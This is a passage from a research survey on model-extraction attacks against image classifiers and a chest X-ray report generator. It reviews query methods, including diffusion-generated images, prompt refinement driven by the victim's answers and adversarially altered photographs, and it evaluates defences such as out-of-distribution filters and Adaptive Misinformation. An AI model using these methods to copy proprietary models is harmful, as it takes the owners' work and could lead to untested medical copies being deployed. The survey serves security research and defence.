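The gap between victims also shrinks when the owner trains the whole network instead of the last layer. A fully trained ResNet-18 reached 96.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the copy agreed with it on 90.89% of images, compared with 91.06% and 94.01% for two fully trained vision transformers. On Caltech, the copy agreed more with a fully trained ResNet-101 (61.67%) than with one of the transformers (56.98%). So the gap between 94% and 73% is mostly due to a weak victim. There is better evidence that a public model helps the attacker. Against a transformer trained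 on indoor scenes, a ResNet-34 copy reached 25.44% agreement, while a ViT-L/16 copy reached 46.79%.

### Why finer tasks are still hard to copy

Even with the victim's own base model, the copy lost 28 points of accuracy on indoor scenes and 31 on Caltech. One reason is the small query budget. Raj and Varma set aside a tenth of the queries for choosing settings, which left 4,500 for training, or an average of fewer than 18 per Caltech class. Some classes got even fewer, because randomly chosen ImageNet photographs don't fall evenly into the victim's classes.

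Hard labels are the other reason. In a separate experiment, the victim and the copy both used ResNet-18 and trained only the last layer, so they had the same 512 features. In principle, 513 soft labels would have been enough to copy the Caltech victim perfectly. With 4,500 hard labels, the copy agreed with the victim on 25.27% of images. Even an attacker who already has the features still needs many queries near the class boundaries to locate 256 classes with hard labels.

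Better features reduce the number of labels needed. When both models started from CLIP, a network trained on about two billion captioned web images, agreement rose to 69.70% on indoor scenes and 71.39% on Caltech. These are the highest figures for those tasks in Raj and Varma's tables.

### Generating realistic queries from the start

Public models can also supply the queries. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, usually guided by a caption. To make an image, it starts from random noise and removes a little at a time until an image that fits the caption, or prompt, remains. Most of the attacks below use Stable Diffusion, which can make recognisable images before the attacker has sent any queries, whereas the generators in DFME and *MAZE* had to learn from the victim how to make useful ones.

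In *Towards Few-Call Model Stealing via Active Self-Paced Knowledge Distillation*, Hondru and Ionescu (2023) say they are the first to use diffusion models to generate images for model extraction. They use prompts such as "an image of a" followed by a class name, and send the target model only as many images as the query budget allows. They then label each remaining image according to the labelled images that the copy represents most similarly, and train the copy on those too. Using the extra images takes more computing time but no more queries.

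*DiMEx* searches for images the victim is uncertain about. Stable Diffusion represents an image by 16,384 numbers, too many to search directly with few queries. The attack therefore searches over a much shorter list, θ, and uses a fixed random matrix A to convert it into the full list, z = Aθ. For each candidate θ, it generates an image, queries the victim, and calculates the entropy of the returned probabilities, which is high near a class boundary. It chooses the next θ using a statistical model of the results so far. Around each promising point, it also generates slightly altered images so that the copy learns how the victim's outputs change nearby.

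The table shows the copy's agreement with the victim in the paper's hard-label setting.

| Victim's task | Queries | DiMEx | ImageNet photographs | DFME |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| House numbers | 2,000 | 52.1% | 45.2% | 35.6% |
| House numbers | 100,000 | 92.4% | 91.2% | 94.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,000 | 41.5% | 35.4% | 25.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100,000 | 83.1% | 79.2% | 85.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,000 | 20.0% | 15.0% | 5.0% |
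| CIFAR-100 | 100,000 | 59.4% | 55.0% | 40.0% |

DiMEx leads after 2,000 queries, but its copy of a house-number reader agrees with the original only half the time, which is too low for a usable product. By 100,000 queries, it still has a clear lead over both alternatives only on CIFAR-100.

There are two reasons to treat these figures with caution. A hard label puts all the probability on one class, so its entropy is always zero and cannot guide the search. The 52.1% therefore probably depends on probabilities that a hard-label API would not return. DFME's reported 85.2% on CIFAR-10 with 100,000 hard labels is also surprisingly high, since that attack needs soft labels to estimate gradients.

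*Stealix* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that DFME became much less accurate when its queries were rounded and it received only hard labels. With 20 million soft labels and no rounding, the DFME copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier reached 87.4% accuracy, close to the original report. Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Rounding the queries to that format removed many of DFME's small changes and cut accuracy to 76.4%. With both rounding and hard labels, accuracy fell to 23.7%. Attacks that use a pretrained generator avoid this problem because they don't need the victim's gradient.

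### Using the victim's answers to improve the prompts

A class name can be a poor prompt for an image generator. One victim model in *Stealix* sorts satellite images into ten types of land use, but asking for "a photo of a highway" produces a view from the roadside. Zhuang and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know the class names or how to describe the domain, but has one real image per class.

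Their attack writes a prompt to match that image, generates ten pictures from it, and sends them to the victim. The prompt's score is the share of pictures that the victim assigns to the intended class c:

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\mathbb{1}\big(f(x_i)=c\big)$$

The attack then keeps the better prompts and writes new prompts based on which generated images the victim accepted and rejected. In one case, the real image for "person" also contained a prominent dog, and the first prompt produced only dogs, all of which the victim rejected. A later prompt without the dog features scored 1. Many of the resulting prompts work even though they are nonsense to a human reader. For residential areas, "an aerial view of a residential area" scored 8.8%, while the attack's own prompt scored 71.0%.

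With 500 hard-label queries per class, Stealix compared as follows with other sources of queries. DFME had two million per class.

| Query images | Satellite images (98.2%) | CIFAR-10 (93.8%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The victim's own training images | 95.6% | 76.7% |
| Stealix | 65.9% | 49.6% |
| Generated from class names | 51.2% | 27.4% |
| Unrelated images | 40.1% | 24.4% |
| DFME | 11.1% | 23.7% |

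The victim's answers clearly helped the generator. But the copy of the satellite classifier was still almost 30 points less accurate than one made with the same number of domain images, so the generator replaced only part of the missing data.

### Did the pretraining data already contain the domain?

A defender of data restriction can object that none of these attackers really lacked domain data. Stable Diffusion and CLIP were trained on enormous collections of web images, which include many cats, lorries, living rooms and house numbers, so an attacker who downloads these models gets the domain data in another form. On this view, the experiments show only how to copy models whose domain data was never restricted.

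The objection is consistent with Shafran and colleagues' argument that the attacker's prior knowledge decides the outcome. They estimate that a randomly sampled image has a 0.00001% chance of belonging to the domain of a CIFAR-10 model. An image is far more likely to belong to that domain if the attacker asks a diffusion model for a frog, because the diffusion model was trained on photographs of frogs.

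The strongest evidence for the objection is an attack by Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *Explore the Vulnerability of Black Box Models via Diffusion Models*. They generated 200,000 images for each task from prompts such as "a photo of a church", and trained the copy on them with the class names as labels before querying the victim. At that point, the copy was 80.6% accurate on CIFAR-10. With this baseline, we can calculate the gain from the victim, which is the relevant measure under Shafran and colleagues' argument.

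| Victim's task | Queries and labels | Accuracy without queries | Accuracy with queries | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 hard | 80.6% | 81.5% | 0.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 200,000 hard | 80.6% | 87.9% | 7.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 soft | 80.6% | 88.8% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 150,000 hard | 45.5% | 60.5% | 15.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 150,000 soft | 45.5% | 72.3% | 26.8 |

In the first row, nearly all of the copy's accuracy came from the generator. In a more extreme case, Shi and colleagues used 30 queries to copy a classifier of ten kinds of bird with 73.6% accuracy. A hard label that picks one of ten classes carries at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, so the victim supplied at most 100 bits in total, which is too little to learn to recognise birds from. Such results are better evidence that the attacker didn't need the victim than that the victim was easy to copy.

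On CIFAR-10, Stealix's copy reached 49.6% after 5,000 queries, far below what Shi and colleagues achieved with no queries, although they used class names and many more generated pictures.

But the objection doesn't explain all of the results. On CIFAR-100, the victim's soft labels added almost 27 points beyond what the generator supplied. Zhuang and colleagues also made variations of one real satellite image per class and trained two copies on them. The copy trained with the victim's labels reached 59.0%, while the one trained with the labels of the original images reached only 29.9%. The generator evidently made pictures that the victim could tell apart but that often didn't show the intended class, so the victim's labels added information the generator lacked. An attacker might have done better than 29.9% without any queries by using a pretrained copy or having a person sort the generated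 pictures.

Whether the objection helps an owner depends on what the owner restricts. Many owners keep only their own training set private. Zhuang and colleagues attacked a public model that detects sexual images. Its training set is not public, but such images are common on the web. With 1,000 queries, the copy reached 73.0% accuracy, compared with 92.0% for the victim and 50% for guessing. The test set had only 200 images, so the copy's accuracy is uncertain by about 6 points either way, but it is well above chance. If a public generator can draw what a model classifies, the owner faces the same risk whether we call this a failure of data restriction or say the data were never restricted.

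These experiments support no firm conclusion about domains that are missing from public models. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* warns that foundation models, large models trained on broad data for many uses, make copying more practical. But when Zhuang and colleagues tested Stealix on medical images that their generator drew badly, it had only a slight advantage over simpler attacks.

### How to test a domain that public models have not seen

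None of these studies removed the victim's domain from the pretraining data. A convincing test would have to remove it from the data used to train the generator, the copy's starting weights, and any model that helps write the prompts. Removing exact duplicates of the victim's images would not be enough, because a generator also learns what fields look like from above from other satellite photographs. Researchers would need either pretraining datasets they can search by caption and visual similarity, or images from a sensor so new that no images of that kind had been published when the public models were trained.

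The test should include a victim trained from scratch, because a base model shared by the victim and the copy can hide the effect of missing data, as in the StolenLoRA experiments. It should also give the attacker no real domain images, because for a rare disease the attacker may be unable to get even one per class.

For every copy, the researchers should report how much querying the victim improved it over a model trained without the victim. That second model should have the same public models and as many generated images as the attacker likes.

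The most informative test would vary how much the generator's training data overlaps with the victim's domain. Researchers could train several small generators on the same general collection, adding zero, a few hundred, or many thousands of domain images, then use each to attack the same victim. If the gain from querying stayed large with no domain images, it could not be explained by overlap in the pretraining data. If the gain appeared only after the generator had trained on domain images, owners of rare images would have good reason to keep them private.

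## Does scarce data protect medical imaging models?

Restricting data should protect models best in medicine, where privacy law limits who may share patients' scans and only specialists can label them. Researchers first tested this on a classifier that sorts retinal photographs into the five grades of diabetic retinopathy. In the Knockoff Nets study, Orekondy and colleagues queried the classifier with ImageNet photographs to train a copy, which was 47.7% accurate, compared with 58.1% for the original. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* repeated the attack on another classifier that was 71.1% accurate and produced a copy that was 53.5% accurate.

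The copies kept 82% and 75% of their victims' accuracy, but accuracy can be misleading here because most of the eyes in this dataset are healthy. gregwchase (2017) counted 25,810 healthy eyes among 35,126 labelled photographs in *EyeNet*, an open-source project that used the same dataset. On a test set with that mix, a program that answered "no retinopathy" to every photograph would be 73.5% accurate, which is higher than either victim.

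Neither test set had that mix, however. For the reproduction, the researchers followed EyeNet's recipe, which adds one mirrored version of each healthy eye and five mirrored or rotated versions of each diseased one, lowering the share of healthy eyes to about 48%. Indirect evidence suggests that the original study's test set was probably much more balanced too. Orekondy and colleagues gave rare grades more weight when they trained the victim model, which raised its test accuracy by about 8 points. That weighting would normally lower accuracy on a test set of mostly healthy eyes. If all five grades were equally common, always guessing the same grade would score 20%.

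A fairer measure is how much of the victim's advantage over constant guessing the copy keeps:

$$\text{share kept}=\frac{a_{\text{copy}}-a_{\text{constant}}}{a_{\text{victim}}-a_{\text{constant}}}$$

| | Original study | Reproduction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Victim's accuracy | 58.1% | 71.1% |
| Copy's accuracy | 47.7% | 53.5% |
| Constant guessing (estimated) | 20% | 48% |
| Share of the advantage kept | 73% | 24% |

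By this measure, the original attack worked fairly well and the reproduction mostly failed. But the reproduction may make the copy look worse than it was. Its test set is almost exactly a fifth of the enlarged collection, which suggests that the researchers split the collection after adding the rotated versions. If so, the victim, unlike the copy, trained on some of the same eyes that appeared in the test set. The copy's accuracy also varied between experiments, reaching 59.3% with soft labels and 54.7% with hard labels in another experiment against the same victim.

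### Copying a model that writes X-ray reports

Newer medical models write text. In *Medical Multimodal Model Stealing Attacks via Adversarial Domain Alignment*, Shen, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) attacked one such model, CheXagent, which has 8 billion parameters and can describe a chest X-ray as a radiologist would. Their attack, ADA-STEAL, queries CheXagent with CIFAR-100 photographs of animals, plants and everyday objects.

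Ordinary photographs reveal less about a report generator than about a classifier that returns soft labels. CheXagent returned only finished text, without the probabilities of alternative words. Shen and colleagues found that ordinary photographs produced simple, repetitive reports that rarely mentioned disease. This is probably because a picture of a mushroom doesn't suggest any particular illness, so the most likely text is a stock description of a normal chest. Such reports give a copy very few examples of how to describe illness. The aircraft photographs failed against the CIFAR-10 classifier for much the same reason.

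ADA-STEAL therefore tries to get more varied reports from the victim. It first trains a copy on the victim's reports for plain photographs. It then asks a general language model, which sees no image, to invent descriptions of normal and abnormal chests, with most of the text describing abnormalities. Next, the attack uses the copy to find small changes to a photograph's pixels that make the copy more likely to write the invented report. Because the copy already partly imitates the victim, the same changes often affect the victim too. The attacker sends the altered photograph to the victim and trains the copy on whatever report it returns. In one example, the victim reported an enlarged heart and low lung volumes for an altered photograph of a mushroom.

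The altered mushroom image still looks nothing like an X-ray, but it now makes the victim model produce the kind of text that a sick patient's X-ray would. The invented reports never enter the copy's training data, so medical errors in them do limited harm.

Shen and colleagues used 1,500 queries. The table shows RadGraph scores on MIMIC-CXR, a large collection of chest X-rays with radiologists' reports. RadGraph extracts findings and the relations between them from a generated report, then compares them with the radiologist's report. The victim model scored 20.7.

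| Model the copy started from | Before the attack | Plain photographs | ADA-STEAL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IDEFICS, a general model | 0.7 | 12.5 | 15.6 |
| CheXagent with a general language model | 0.6 | 16.3 | 18.7 |

On IU X-Ray, a smaller collection, the second copy came even closer to the victim, scoring 25.8 to the victim's 26.1. Shen and colleagues suggest that this collection is easier because its images and reports are less varied.

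### What the stronger copy started with

The second copy was much closer to the medical domain than its CIFAR-100 queries suggest. Chen, Varma and colleagues (2024) describe in *CheXagent* how they built the victim. An image encoder turns the X-ray into features, and a bridging network converts these into input for a language model, which writes the report. They trained the encoder and the bridging network on X-rays and text from MIMIC-CXR and two other collections.

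Shen and colleagues made the copy by replacing only CheXagent's language model, using the general-purpose Mistral-7B, and keeping the parts that process X-rays. Those parts had already been trained on the same collection that later supplied the test, so the attack mainly involved training a new language model to put existing medical features into words. The score of 18.7 is therefore poor evidence of what an attacker with no medical data could achieve.

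IDEFICS is a better test because its developers trained it on general images and text from the web. Its copy scored 15.6, three quarters of the victim's score. But this score, too, needs to be compared with that of constant guessing. A report of a normal heart and lungs will match part of many real reports, and the copy trained on repetitive answers to plain photographs already scored 12.5. Shen and colleagues don't give the score of a fixed normal report, so nobody can tell how much of the 15.6 comes from recognising disease.

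The experiments also don't show how much real X-rays would have helped an attacker, because Shen and colleagues report no copy trained only on unaltered X-rays. They did run ADA-STEAL starting from MIMIC-CXR images, expecting this to give the best result an attacker could achieve. With smaller pixel changes than in the main experiment, the IDEFICS copy scored 7.9, compared with 14.1 when the attack started from CIFAR-100. They think the pixel changes distorted the X-rays.

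### Querying with public scans of the same organ

An attacker targeting a medical model doesn't have to use unrelated images such as mushrooms. Raj, Swaika and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks*, consider natural photographs poorly suited to the attack. They assume that the attacker downloads public scans of the same kind the model works on, which are problem-domain data in the terms used earlier.

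One of their victim models detects gallbladder cancer in ultrasound images. Its developers trained it on only 1,255 images from 218 patients. The attacker had 15,800 frames from 64 public ultrasound videos, sent 5,000 of them to the model and received hard labels. The second victim model uses ultrasound images to distinguish COVID-19, bacterial pneumonia and healthy lungs. The attacker again sent 5,000 public images.

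| Victim's task | Victim's accuracy | Copies' accuracy | Constant guessing (estimated) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gallbladder: normal, benign or malignant | 90.2% | 62.3% to 77.1% | 44% |
| Lungs: COVID-19, pneumonia or healthy | 89.9% | 63.9% to 66.0% | about 50% |

The best gallbladder copy used QueryWise. Like MixMatch, this method also trains on predicted labels for the images the attacker never sent to the target model. With the same network, QueryWise raised accuracy from 71.3% to 77.1%. The published percentages fit a test set of 122 images, so the gain is seven images.

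Raj and colleagues point out that the best copy was more accurate than two radiologists, who had scored 70.0% and 68.3%. The copy detected 90% of the cancers, compared with 71% and 73% for the radiologists, but it also wrongly flagged 24% of the patients without cancer, compared with 13% and 19% for the radiologists and 10% for the victim model.

The lung copies were worse than their overall accuracy suggests. The most accurate one recognised 40% of the COVID-19 cases, compared with 83% for the victim model, even though the attacker had thousands of lung scans made with the right kind of machine.

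The difference between the two tasks may partly reflect how closely the queries matched each victim's training data. Largely the same research group published the gallbladder images and the gallbladder videos, so the videos may resemble the victim's training data more than an outsider's scans would. Raj and colleagues did not vary the source of the queries for these two victims. The small number of hard labels must also account for some of the loss.

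### How scarce medical images are

All of these victim models were trained on data that other people can get. The retinal photographs come from a public 2015 competition, which released 35,126 images for training and 53,576 for testing. Anyone who wants a retinal classifier can download the labelled images and train one without querying the victim. The experiments simulate scarcity by barring the attacker from using datasets that a real attacker would look for first.

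For common kinds of scan, these collections are large. *Conditional Diffusion Models are Medical Image Classifiers that Provide Explainability and Uncertainty* (2025) uses CheXpert, which has more than 200,000 chest X-rays labelled for 14 diseases, and ISIC, which has more than 35,000 labelled images of skin lesions. MIMIC-CXR has about 369,000 training images with reports. Researchers must complete a course and sign an agreement before downloading it, which deters casual misuse but doesn't keep the images secret. Chen and colleagues describe medical image-text data as severely limited by privacy concerns, yet they assembled about 1.1 million different X-ray images for training from existing public datasets.

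Some conditions have few images even in large datasets. In the retinal competition, the rarest grade has fewer than a thousand photographs, while the most common has 30 times as many. *Conditional Diffusion Models are Medical Image Classifiers that Provide Explainability and Uncertainty* had to cut ISIC to 10,212 images to compare equal numbers of melanomas and harmless lesions, about 5,100 of each. An attacker can easily find chest X-rays but may find very few that show a particular rare disease.

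An attacker who finds only unlabelled scans can use the victim model to label them, and its labels may even be better for training than clinicians' labels. When Orekondy and colleagues trained copies of a retinal model on its own training photographs, the model's soft labels worked better than the clinicians' grades. They attribute this to the steadying effect of soft labels in a dataset where some grades are rare.

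Keeping a hospital's archive private therefore does little to protect a model that reads ordinary chest X-rays. It could do much more for a model trained on a rare disease or a new type of scanner, for which no public collection exists. None of these studies attacked such a model. The gallbladder classifier comes closest, but the attacker still found 64 suitable videos.

### What 96% agreement means for patients

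A copy that usually agrees with a medical model may still be unsafe to use in its place. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* tested this in 2026 on classifiers of small medical images, including one that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. The attacker had domain data, and both the original model and the copy started from ImageNet weights.

The researchers then made thousands of variants of the copy by randomly switching off between 1% and 10% of its units, a technique called dropout. The variants all agreed with the pneumonia victim on about 96% of the test images. To see how much they differed among themselves, the study compares each variant h with a reference copy h₀ in two ways:

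$$\text{discrepancy}=\max_h \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\big(h(x_i)\neq h_0(x_i)\big),\qquad \text{ambiguity}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_h \mathbb{1}\big(h(x_i)\neq h_0(x_i)\big)$$

Discrepancy is the largest share of images on which any single variant disagrees with the reference copy. Ambiguity is the share of images on which at least one variant disagrees with it. Suppose there are 100 images and 20 variants, and each variant disagrees with the reference copy on a different three images. Discrepancy is then 3%, but ambiguity is 60%.

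For the pneumonia classifier, discrepancy stayed below 4.4%, while ambiguity rose from 30% with the least dropout to 74% with the most. Ambiguity was high partly because each dropout rate had 5,000 variants, any of which could disagree. The variants were all alterations of one copy of the classifier, and separately trained copies might differ more or less.

Two copies that each agree with the victim model on 96% of patients can disagree with each other on up to 8%. An attacker would deploy only one copy, though, so the 4% of patients on whom that copy disagrees with the victim matters more in practice. The agreement rate also doesn't show which patients get different answers. In the same study's US census experiments, copies with similar agreement rates differed in how evenly their errors fell on Black and white people. The study did not repeat this test on medical images.

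A clinic therefore can't rely on the original model's clinical trials as evidence that a copy is safe. Someone has to test the copy on scans from patients whose diagnoses are known. An attacker without such scans might extract a fairly good model but, as in the data-free attacks, could not measure how good it is. This could make a stolen medical model hard to sell to a careful buyer, even when scarce data doesn't prevent the theft. Scarce data would not stop a hospital group that could test the copy on its own diagnosed patients.

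## Can a provider recognise queries from outside the domain and answer them falsely?

Public photographs were enough to copy several of the classifiers described above, but the APIs in those experiments returned the model's true output for every query. A provider could instead put a filter for unusual queries in front of the model. A filter that checks each image on its own needs no record of earlier queries, so an attacker can't avoid it by spreading the queries over many accounts.

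A filter's detection rate is the share of attack queries it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of customers' images it flags. A stricter threshold raises both rates.

### A classifier with two classes, "domain" and "other"

*Extraction of Complex DNN Models* tests a simple filter of this kind. The researchers froze a ResNet-101 network pretrained on ImageNet and trained a new last layer to separate the victim's training images from 90,000 ImageNet photographs. Training this layer takes only minutes on an ordinary processor. The attacker in the test then sent 10,000 other ImageNet photographs.

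In a separate experiment, the researchers assumed that the filter caught every attack query and that the API returned the victim's probabilities in shuffled order. The last column of the table is therefore a best case for the provider.

| Victim's task | Attack queries flagged | Genuine images passed | Copy from true answers | Copy from shuffled answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 43 traffic signs | 99% | 99% | 94.8% | 18.8% |
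| Retinal images | 99% | 99% | 53.5% | 28.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96% | 96% | 88.2% | 2.88% |
| 200 bird species | 93% | 93% | 70.9% | 20.1% |
| 256 kinds of object (Caltech) | 63% | 56% | 72.7% | 29.6% |

The filter works well for retinas and traffic signs, which look nothing like most public photographs. It fails for Caltech, whose images are ordinary photographs of objects. It flagged 44% of the genuine Caltech images and missed 37% of the attack queries, and the paper calls it unsuitable for deployment. On the same dataset, three existing detection methods caught at most 13% of the attack queries when their thresholds were set to let 95% of genuine images through.

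The results hardly changed when the attacker used photographs from OpenImages, which was not used to train the filter. But on two of the tasks, the filter may have learned partly to recognise blur. The researchers enlarged the CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign images from 32 to 224 pixels a side, which made them blurry, while ImageNet photographs are sharp at that size. If so, an attacker could get past the filter more often by shrinking each photograph and enlarging it again.

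The accuracies in the last column differ from chance, so the shuffled answers apparently still carried information about the classes. If the shuffling had been completely random, the copies would have done no better than guessing, which gives 0.4% on Caltech and 10% on CIFAR-10. The Caltech copy reached 29.6%, and the CIFAR-10 copy did worse than guessing. To be wrong that often, a copy must have learned something, such as which class to avoid. An attacker who worked out the pattern in the shuffling might recover more of the information.

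A real filter also misses some queries. At a detection rate of 96%, an attacker who sends 100,000 photographs gets 4,000 true answers among 96,000 false ones. If the detection rate is d, the attacker needs 1/(1 − d) times as many queries to get the same number of true answers. That is 25 times as many for CIFAR-10, 100 times for traffic signs, and less than 3 times for Caltech. The attacker still has to work out which answers are true, but the photographs the filter misses are probably the ones most like the domain, so they may be more useful than average.

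### Adaptive Misinformation

Kariyappa and Qureshi's 2019 defence uses the victim model to detect queries from outside the domain. It accepts an image as a customer's only if the model is confident, meaning that the highest probability in the soft label, y_max, is above a threshold τ.

An ordinary network can assign high confidence to images unlike any it was trained on, so a confidence threshold is an unreliable test without further training. When *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* applied one to the retinal classifier, it flagged 5% of the genuine images and 5% of the ImageNet photographs, which is no better than flagging images at random.

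Kariyappa and Qureshi therefore train the victim to be unsure about other images. During training they show it a set of outliers, x′, and minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(f(x),y)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[L(f(x'),U)\big],$$

where L is the cross-entropy, U gives every class the same probability, and λ sets the weight of the second term. The first term rewards correct answers on domain images, and the second rewards evenly spread probabilities on outliers. For the CIFAR-10 victim, the outliers came from ImageNet and the attacker's queries came from CIFAR-100.

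A second network, f̂, supplies the false answers. Kariyappa and Qureshi train it on the victim's own images, but to be wrong. Its loss is smallest when it gives the correct class a probability of zero. The API then returns a mixture of the two networks' outputs:

$$y'=(1-\alpha)\,f(x)+\alpha\,\hat f(x),\qquad \alpha=\frac{1}{1+e^{\nu\,(y_{\max}-\tau)}}$$

The share of misinformation, α, falls smoothly as the victim becomes more confident. But with ν = 1000, the value used in the experiments, nearly all of the drop occurs within a very narrow range around τ. If τ is 0.9, the answer is 99.3% misinformation for an image with a top probability of 0.895 and 0.7% for one with 0.905.

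Kariyappa and Qureshi report that the defence lowers the copy's accuracy by up to 40% and the accuracy honest users get by less than 0.5%. The loss for honest users was much larger in the paper's most striking example, a classifier of 17 kinds of flower. An attacker with 50,000 ImageNet queries got a copy with only 14.3% accuracy, but at that setting the defence also lowered the model's accuracy for honest users from 98.2% to 91.1%.

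An attacker who knows about the defence could train only on the most confident answers, since these are more likely to come from the real model. Kariyappa and Qureshi reply that the provider can adjust the probabilities until both networks look equally confident. They also argue that so few queries get true answers that the attacker would need to send many more.

Data-free attacks do have such budgets. In *Model-Guardian*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested Adaptive Misinformation against several of them, allowing 20 million queries on CIFAR-10. The defence reduced the DFME copy's accuracy from 88.1% to 82.0% and the DisGUIDE copy's from 94.0% to 88.2%, while reducing the victim's by 0.9 points. The copies lost only about 6 points even though the attackers had no domain images, which should have been the easiest case for the defence. If even 5% of 20 million queries get true answers,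 the attacker receives a million of them. The undefended DFME figure matches the one Truong and colleagues published, so Yang and colleagues may have copied it instead of rerunning the attack. In that case, the DFME drop would not measure the defence's effect exactly.

### Detecting images that are hard to reconstruct

Adaptive Misinformation needs a set of outliers, and the provider can't know how closely these resemble an attacker's images. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SAME*, avoid this by training only on the victim's images. They use a masked autoencoder, a network that receives an image with parts hidden and fills them in. After training on pictures of frogs and lorries, it should fill in a frog well and an unfamiliar object badly. The filter gives each image x an anomaly score,

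$$S(x)=\alpha\,\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+(1-\alpha)\,\lVert f(x)-f_{\text{aux}}(\hat x)\rVert^2,$$

where x̂ is the reconstruction and α is now just a weight between 0 and 1. The first term measures how badly the autoencoder reconstructed the image. The second compares the victim's answer with that of an auxiliary model trained on reconstructed images. It helps to catch domain images that an attacker has altered slightly, because the autoencoder reconstructs these well.

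The table shows how many genuine images the filter flagged when Xie and colleagues set it to catch 95% of the attack queries. The attackers sent 6,000 queries against CIFAR-10 and 1,000 against the handwritten digits.

| Victim's task | Attack queries | Genuine images flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Handwritten digits from another collection | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Images generated by DFME | 12.5% |
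| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 photographs | 44.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Altered versions of 200 seed images from the domain | 56.7% |

On CIFAR-10, the false-alarm rate rises as the queries become more like the domain. CIFAR-100 photographs are the same size as CIFAR-10 photographs and come from the same source, so the filter cannot detect them by blur. To catch 95% of them, it has to wrongly flag almost half of the customers' images. Training on outliers did worse, with a false-alarm rate of 60.8% on the same queries. Xie and colleagues also found that outlier training made the victim less accurate, with 80.8% accuracy compared with 83.3% under their own method.

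### Detecting traces of image generators

Attackers can also make queries that look like they came from the domain. According to *DiMEx*, earlier data-free attacks could be detected because they began with a burst of noise, and queries generated with Stable Diffusion avoid this. A filter that checks only whether an image shows a retina would let a convincing generated retina through.

Yang and colleagues look for signs that a computer generated the image, whatever it shows. Image generators typically enlarge small grids of numbers in several steps, and this leaves faint, unnatural patterns. To bring out the patterns, the filter passes each query through a network M that was trained to tell real pictures from generated ones, and computes how the sum of its outputs would change with each pixel:

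$$g=\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{sum}(M(x))}{\partial x}$$

The resulting map keeps the traces of generation but much less of the picture's content. Three classifiers, each trained on a different kind of generated image, check the map, and the filter flags the query if any of them does. The filter caught 94.9% of the queries from seven data-free attacks, with 4.1% false alarms. Classifiers trained on the images themselves caught only 72.5%, with 8.0% false alarms.

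The filter also flagged at least 94% of the batches of 50 images from each of six diffusion models. Those models date from 2021 and 2022, and the traces in newer generators' images may be fainter. The filter does not stop an attacker who uses public photographs, because those are real images.

A flagged query gets a distorted answer. The system adds the same number r to all k probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1:

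$$p''_i=\frac{p_i+r}{1+kr}$$

With r = 0.5, the retinal grader's answer of 70%, 20%, 8%, 1% and 1% becomes about 34%, 20%, 17%, 15% and 15%. The order of the grades stays the same, so a customer whose image was flagged by mistake still gets the right top grade. But an attacker who knows r can recover the original probabilities exactly, as p_i = (1 + kr)p″_i − r. An attacker who doesn't know r can estimate it from the smallest values, because the original probabilities of the least likely classes are usually close to zero.

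Most of the protection comes from ending the attack early, and the distorted answers add little. Once an account has sent 50,000 queries, the system closes it if more than half were flagged. The DFME copy of the CIFAR-10 classifier reached 11.8% accuracy against the full system, 15.2% without the distorted answers, and 53.5% without the detector, which the cut-off depends on. Yang and colleagues concede that they cannot stop an attacker who uses several accounts.

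### Why these filters fail against an attacker with domain images

Suppose the attacker's images have the same distribution as the customers' images. Let P be the distribution of customers' images, Q that of the attacker's images, and A the set of images that a filter flags. The detection rate is Q(A) and the false-alarm rate is P(A). For every possible filter,

$$Q(A)-P(A)\;\le\;\mathrm{TV}(P,Q),$$

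where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of images. It is 1 if they never overlap and 0 if they are identical. In the identical case, a filter that catches 90% of the attacker's queries also flags 90% of the customers' images. A bigger network or more training data would not help.

Detecting generated images is a partial exception, because even a generated retinal image that looks perfect may carry traces that a real photograph lacks. Detection is then possible because the two distributions still differ. If the attacker sends real retinal photographs, the bound applies in full.

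Theoretical work on out-of-distribution detection comes to similar conclusions. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) notes that error-free detection is impossible in general if the in-domain and out-of-domain distributions overlap. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves that detection is unlearnable in some settings even when they don't. One difficulty is that a provider has to build the filter before seeing the attacker's images.

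These filters therefore depend on the second assumption behind data restriction, that an attacker's queries look different from customers'. If attackers have no retinal photographs, a filter can make up for the failure of the first assumption by stopping outside images from revealing what the retinal grader has learned, much as Shafran and colleagues' hybrid victim did. But the filter cannot recognise queries from attackers who do have retinal photographs, and these attackers can also extract the model more easily.

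Researchers who build these defences have acknowledged this weakness. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* concludes that it is inherent in every method that looks for out-of-distribution queries. Shafran and colleagues add that no defence can stop an attacker who sends only domain images without also making the model worse on its own task. *ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) calls the assumption that attack queries differ from normal ones a strong one in practice, and *ADS-C* (2026) calls detection based on it futile against attackers with domain data. Some newer defences therefore alter the answers without assuming that attack queries are unusual.

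Many real attackers fall between the two cases. Problem-domain data, such as retinal photographs from another country's clinics, partly overlap with the customers' images. A filter that rejects all of these data will therefore also reject some customers' images.

### What Tramèr's result implies for these filters

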